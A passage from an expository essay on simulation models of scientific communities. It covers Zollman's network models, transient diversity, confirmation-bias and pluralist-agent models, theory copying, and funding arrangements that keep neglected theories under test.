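3. The doctors report their results to the colleagues they are linked to.
4. They all revise their confidence by Bayes's rule.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they all use the old drug or are all nearly certain that the new one is better.

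The new drug should cure about 501 patients in 1,000, but chance can easily move the total by 15 or more. In about 46 percent of tests, it will cure fewer than 500, which counts as evidence against it even though it is the better drug. If it cures s patients in a test, the result multiplies the odds that it is better by (0.501 ÷ 0.499)^(2s − 1,000). A total of 480 multiplies them by 0.85, which would lower a doctor's confidence in the new drug from 52 to 48 percent and make the doctor switch to the old one. About one test in ten gives a result at least that bad.

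Doctors who wrongly stay with the new drug keep producing evidence about it. But if they all wrongly go back to the old drug, whose cure rate they already know, they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their error.

### Slower agreement

Zollman (2007) used this model to compare communities ranging from the most connected, where every agent saw every result, to the least connected, a ring where each agent saw only its own results and those of two neighbours. The highly connected groups agreed sooner, but the sparsely connected ones were more likely to agree on the better option. If one of ten doctors gets a total of 480, all ten see it in a fully connected group, and everyone whose confidence was between 50 and 54 percent abandons the new drug at once. In a ring, only three doctors see it, and the other seven continue as before.

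In 2010 Zollman found that strong starting opinions can have a similar effect. In this version each agent's opinion works like a tally of past successes and failures. Suppose one agent starts as if it had seen 3 successes in 5 trials and another as if it had seen 3,000 in 5,000, so both expect a success rate of 60 percent. After a test with 480 successes in 1,000 trials, the first expects 48 percent and the second 58 percent. The second agent is stubborn, but it counts every result at full value and would change its mind after enough contrary results.

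Zollman called the benefit transient diversity because the disagreement has to last long enough for the group to test both options and then end. Sparse links and extreme starting opinions can each prolong disagreement, but Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes his warning that together they "make the diversity too stable", so that the group does worse than with either alone.

In *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*, Peters recounts Zollman's historical example of research into the cause of stomach ulcers. In the 1950s some researchers suspected bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria living in the stomach in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. But he had used a stain that makes the relevant species hard to see. Most researchers dropped the bacterial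 hypothesis and did not learn until the 1980s that Palmer was wrong.

A few stubborn believers in the bacterial theory might have repeated the work with a better stain. But supporters of the acid theory were stubborn too, and Zollman thinks this helped to delay the correction. Making everyone in the field more stubborn would have strengthened both sides. The field needed stubborn members on the losing side, or just a second laboratory with a reason to check Palmer's negative result.

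### Only when the problem is hard

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the 2007 model with a much wider range of settings, simulating each combination at least 10,000 times. In groups of ten that ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of a ring over a fully connected group fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. At that rate, only about 5 percent of tests make the better option look worse, compared with 46 percent in the original setting, so a sparse network has few misleading results to keep from spreading.

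Larger groups also gained little from being connected in a ring. With 100 agents and the original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it 100 percent of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Few communities would wait about 100 times as long to avoid an error that occurs less than 1 percent of the time.

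Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links between researchers help only when there are few researchers, small batches of data and very similar options. They never found that fewer links made the final answer less accurate, so the drawback is delay. They also doubt that anyone can tell which real communities meet those conditions. A small field studying weak effects with little data might meet them, but it could also collect more data before drawing conclusions.

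### Agents who ignore improbable evidence

In the simulations described so far, the agents never dismiss a result because they dislike it. Gabriel and O'Connor, in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, present a model in which they do. They had published the full study in 2024. Option B succeeds 50 percent of the time and option A 49.9 percent, and the agents know neither rate. Each agent tests whichever option it currently rates higher 1,000 times and sees everyone else's results. Before using another agent's result, it calculates how probable that exact result was, given its present opinion. It then accepts the result with this chance:

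chance of accepting = (probability of the result)^t

The number t sets the strength of the bias. When t is 0, the agent accepts every result. If a result has a probability of 0.1, the agent has a 56 percent chance of accepting it when t is 0.25 and a 32 percent chance when t is 0.5. Agents always accept their own results.

Gabriel and O'Connor simulated groups of 3 to 11 agents, 1,000 times for each setting. At every group size, more bias (up to t = 0.75, the highest value they tried) made the group more likely to settle on B. Agents who preferred B needed more evidence before they gave it up, so groups usually tested both options for longer, but they also took longer to agree. Without bias, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds. With t at 0.75, a few percent of groups were still divided after 20,000 rounds or more, and Gabriel and O'Connor ran those simulations for 30,000 rounds. As with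 sparse networks, bias hardly helped when the problem was easy. If A succeeded only 47.5 percent of the time, nearly every group found B without bias.

These agents are more closed-minded than they sound. A test of 1,000 trials has 1,001 possible results, so even the most expected one is improbable. For an agent that is already sure an option succeeds half the time, the rule gives these chances of accepting a colleague's result:

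| Successes in 1,000 trials | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 530 | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 550 | 11% | 1.3% | 0.15% |

The agent is most likely to ignore surprising results, as it should be in a model of bias, but it also ignores most results that agree with it perfectly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from agents hearing less from one another, as in Zollman's rings, and not from bias. The 2024 study partly answers this worry, because bias still helped in another version where agents considered only which option a result favoured and how confident they were in that option.

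The same study found that a stricter rule, under which agents discarded every result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold, did harm. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 percent and an agent starts with a vague impression that B succeeds a quarter of the time, as if it had seen one success and three failures. A typical result for B is 500 successes in 1,000 trials. The agent gives this result a probability of about 0.075 percent and discards it. Since the agent prefers A, it never tests B itself, and it can keep discarding its colleagues' results forever. Under the gradual rule with t at 0.25, it would accept about one such result in six, and accepting just one would raise its estimate of B's success rate to almost 50 percent.

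With the strict rule, some groups split permanently into supporters of A and supporters of B, even though linked agents kept sharing results. The higher the threshold, the more groups split and the fewer agreed on B. When agents accepted only very probable results, groups almost always split. A slight bias of this kind sometimes helped a little, but a strong one left fewer agents with the right answer. The crucial difference is whether evidence can eventually change a stubborn agent's mind, as it can for a scientist who gives a theory a probability of 0.999999 but not for one who gives it a probability of 1.

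Unlike real scientists, the simulated agents always count their own successes correctly and report them honestly, though they may ignore other people's results. René Blondlot's expectations, by contrast, affected what he saw in his own laboratory. If agents who preferred B recorded successes that had not happened, their stubbornness would keep B under test but also add false evidence to the pool.

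### Whether biased scientists do the work better

Peters argues that a bias that makes one person less reliable can make a group more reliable. On this view, many philosophers are too strict when they say that a scientist's values have no place in research if they push it towards a conclusion chosen in advance. For example, five scientists might have four weeks to decide between five explanations of how life began. They could each examine all five impartially, or each could prefer a different explanation, look for evidence in its favour and defend it against the other four.

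Peters expects the second group to learn more. A biased scientist who meets contrary evidence will question other assumptions before giving up a favoured explanation, so the group explores every explanation more deeply. Other members will catch that scientist's mistakes, because people are better at criticising arguments they think are someone else's. In an experiment Peters describes, participants evaluated arguments presented as other people's, though some were their own. About half didn't notice, and more than half of those rejected their own argument, more often when it was invalid.

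Peters answers the objection that scientists who are free to ignore contrary evidence will become dogmatic by distinguishing bias from dogmatism. A biased person may overlook contrary evidence but still give way once it becomes strong and impossible to miss. Peters also defends some dogmatism. It can protect a theory from being dropped too early, as in the case of ulcers. It can also force opponents to improve their arguments and lead someone to try an approach that more open-minded people would rule out. The group can still reach the right conclusion as long as most of its members are willing to change their minds.

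This reply works only if the group has a variety of views, real criticism, and a fairly equal division of power and resources, and Peters acknowledges that these conditions are often missing. If all five scientists preferred the same explanation, their biases would reinforce one another, and if one of them controlled the others' funding, the others might never voice their criticism. A group can do very badly when many of its members stop responding to evidence, as happens under the strict rule in Gabriel and O'Connor's model.

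Peters's argument also assumes part of what it needs to prove. Peters says that impartial scientists would search less thoroughly because they "simply care less" about any one explanation. But someone who cares deeply about how life began could spend four weeks developing an explanation assigned by a colleague. Peters answers such suggestions by citing evidence that money, praise and other external rewards can weaken people's own interest in a task. That evidence is a reason to be careful with bonuses, but it does not show that scientists need a favourite answer, because curiosity about the question is also an internal motive.

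### Holding two theories at once

In all these models an agent works on one option at a time, so the group needs different agents to keep different options under study. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents who each keep two theories in mind, simple versions of the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Both concern how completely a substance burns, how much gas it takes up and how its weight changes, but the phlogiston theory predicts that the substance gets lighter and the oxygen theory that it gets heavier. A "pluralist" agent keeps a separate set of estimates and a probability for each theory, while a "monist" agent has only one set of estimates.

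In the first simulation, 16 pluralists saw things get lighter for 80 rounds and then get heavier. They came to favour phlogiston, became uncertain after the evidence changed, and then switched to oxygen. Monists can only adjust their numbers, so they cannot switch from one explanation to another.

The agents could tell one another what each theory predicted, how strongly they favoured each theory, or both. In another simulation, eight agents saw only gas uptake and eight saw only changes in weight. When they shared only predictions, the agents who saw gas uptake came to favour phlogiston and those who saw weight changes came to favour oxygen, although the two groups were in contact throughout. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, all 16 came to favour oxygen. In a third simulation, four well-informed agents and 20 poorly informed ones had to respond to a change in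 the evidence. When they shared only predictions, the poorly informed agents predicted slightly more accurately but moved towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than agents who shared nothing.

The pluralists resemble scientists who follow Thomas Chamberlin's advice to develop several theories at once. They kept both theories available without being stubborn, but partly because the programmers never let them discard one. Hallgren and colleagues say that they did not test whether keeping an unpopular theory is worthwhile, and that their agents neither chose experiments nor invented theories. The simulations also leave out the fact that a scientist who develops two theories has less time for each, which is one reason to divide the work between people.

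### Copying what seems to work

A community can also lose its diversity because its members are too quick to adopt theories that seem better than their own. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of communities of 20 to 200 agents. Each agent experimented on an artificial world with patches of regularity among random noise. Its theory was a small neural network, a program that learns to make predictions from examples. Agents could copy parts of one another's theories. They could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data collected so far, while Louis and Dubova could also check it against the world itself.

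The agents' theories consistently seemed better than they were, even in communities where nobody copied anyone. The gap grew as the world became more complicated, and it was larger where agents strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful. Such copying improved the worst theories, made the best ones worse, and barely changed the average. In the worst quarter of theories, the typical error was 114 with a strong preference for success and 168 with none. In the best quarter, it was 88 with the preference, even in communities that were good at recognising quality, and 68 without it.

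Louis and Dubova then had a computer search for the habits that would make theories look most successful. The search selected strong copying of success and theories flexible enough to fit noise. Compared with communities using randomly chosen settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for how good their theories looked and the 32nd for how good they were.

These results suggest that a scientist who ignores fashion can help a field, especially if the field's progress depends more on its best theory than on its average one. They do not show that scientists should cling to their own theories, because members of the communities that produced the best theories copied one another more or less at random, which requires no loyalty to any theory. All the agents in a community also followed the same policy, so the simulations cannot show what a few stubborn members would add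 to a community of followers.

### Other ways to keep a theory alive

In all of these models, a community benefits because someone keeps testing an option that others would drop. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five influences on whether a group settles too early on a bad theory: the density of links, the size of the community, the strength of starting beliefs, the way agents learn, and weak ties between them. It finds that reducing the number of links is only one way to prevent this. A funding agency could reserve money for a neglected theory, a laboratory could assign it to someone, or a researcher could endorse it without believing it.

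Deliberate arrangements let someone choose how many people work on each theory, whereas the number of stubborn supporters each theory has depends on temperament. In the example based on Kitcher's formula, two stubborn chemists working on the less likely theory would raise the chance of success from 58.9 to 68.3 percent, while an agency that paid eight chemists to work on it would raise the chance to 78.5 percent. If 15 of the 20 chemists were stubborn supporters of the less likely theory, too many people would be working on it. But an agency that funded only the most promising theory would steer all 20 chemists toward it, and the stubborn ones might then be the only people working on the alternative.

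The simulated agents have no emotions, and each performs the same number of tests whatever it believes. The models therefore cannot be used to test whether attachment makes scientists work harder, but they can be used to estimate how much it would matter if it did. If the eight chemists assigned to the less likely theory did not care about it and did half as much work as the other 12, the community's chance of success would fall from 78.5 to 71.1 percent. That is still well above the 58.9 percent it would have if everyone worked on the likelier theory. Dividing the chemists would be better than assigning them all to the likelier theory as long as the eight did more than about a tenth of the normal amount of work.
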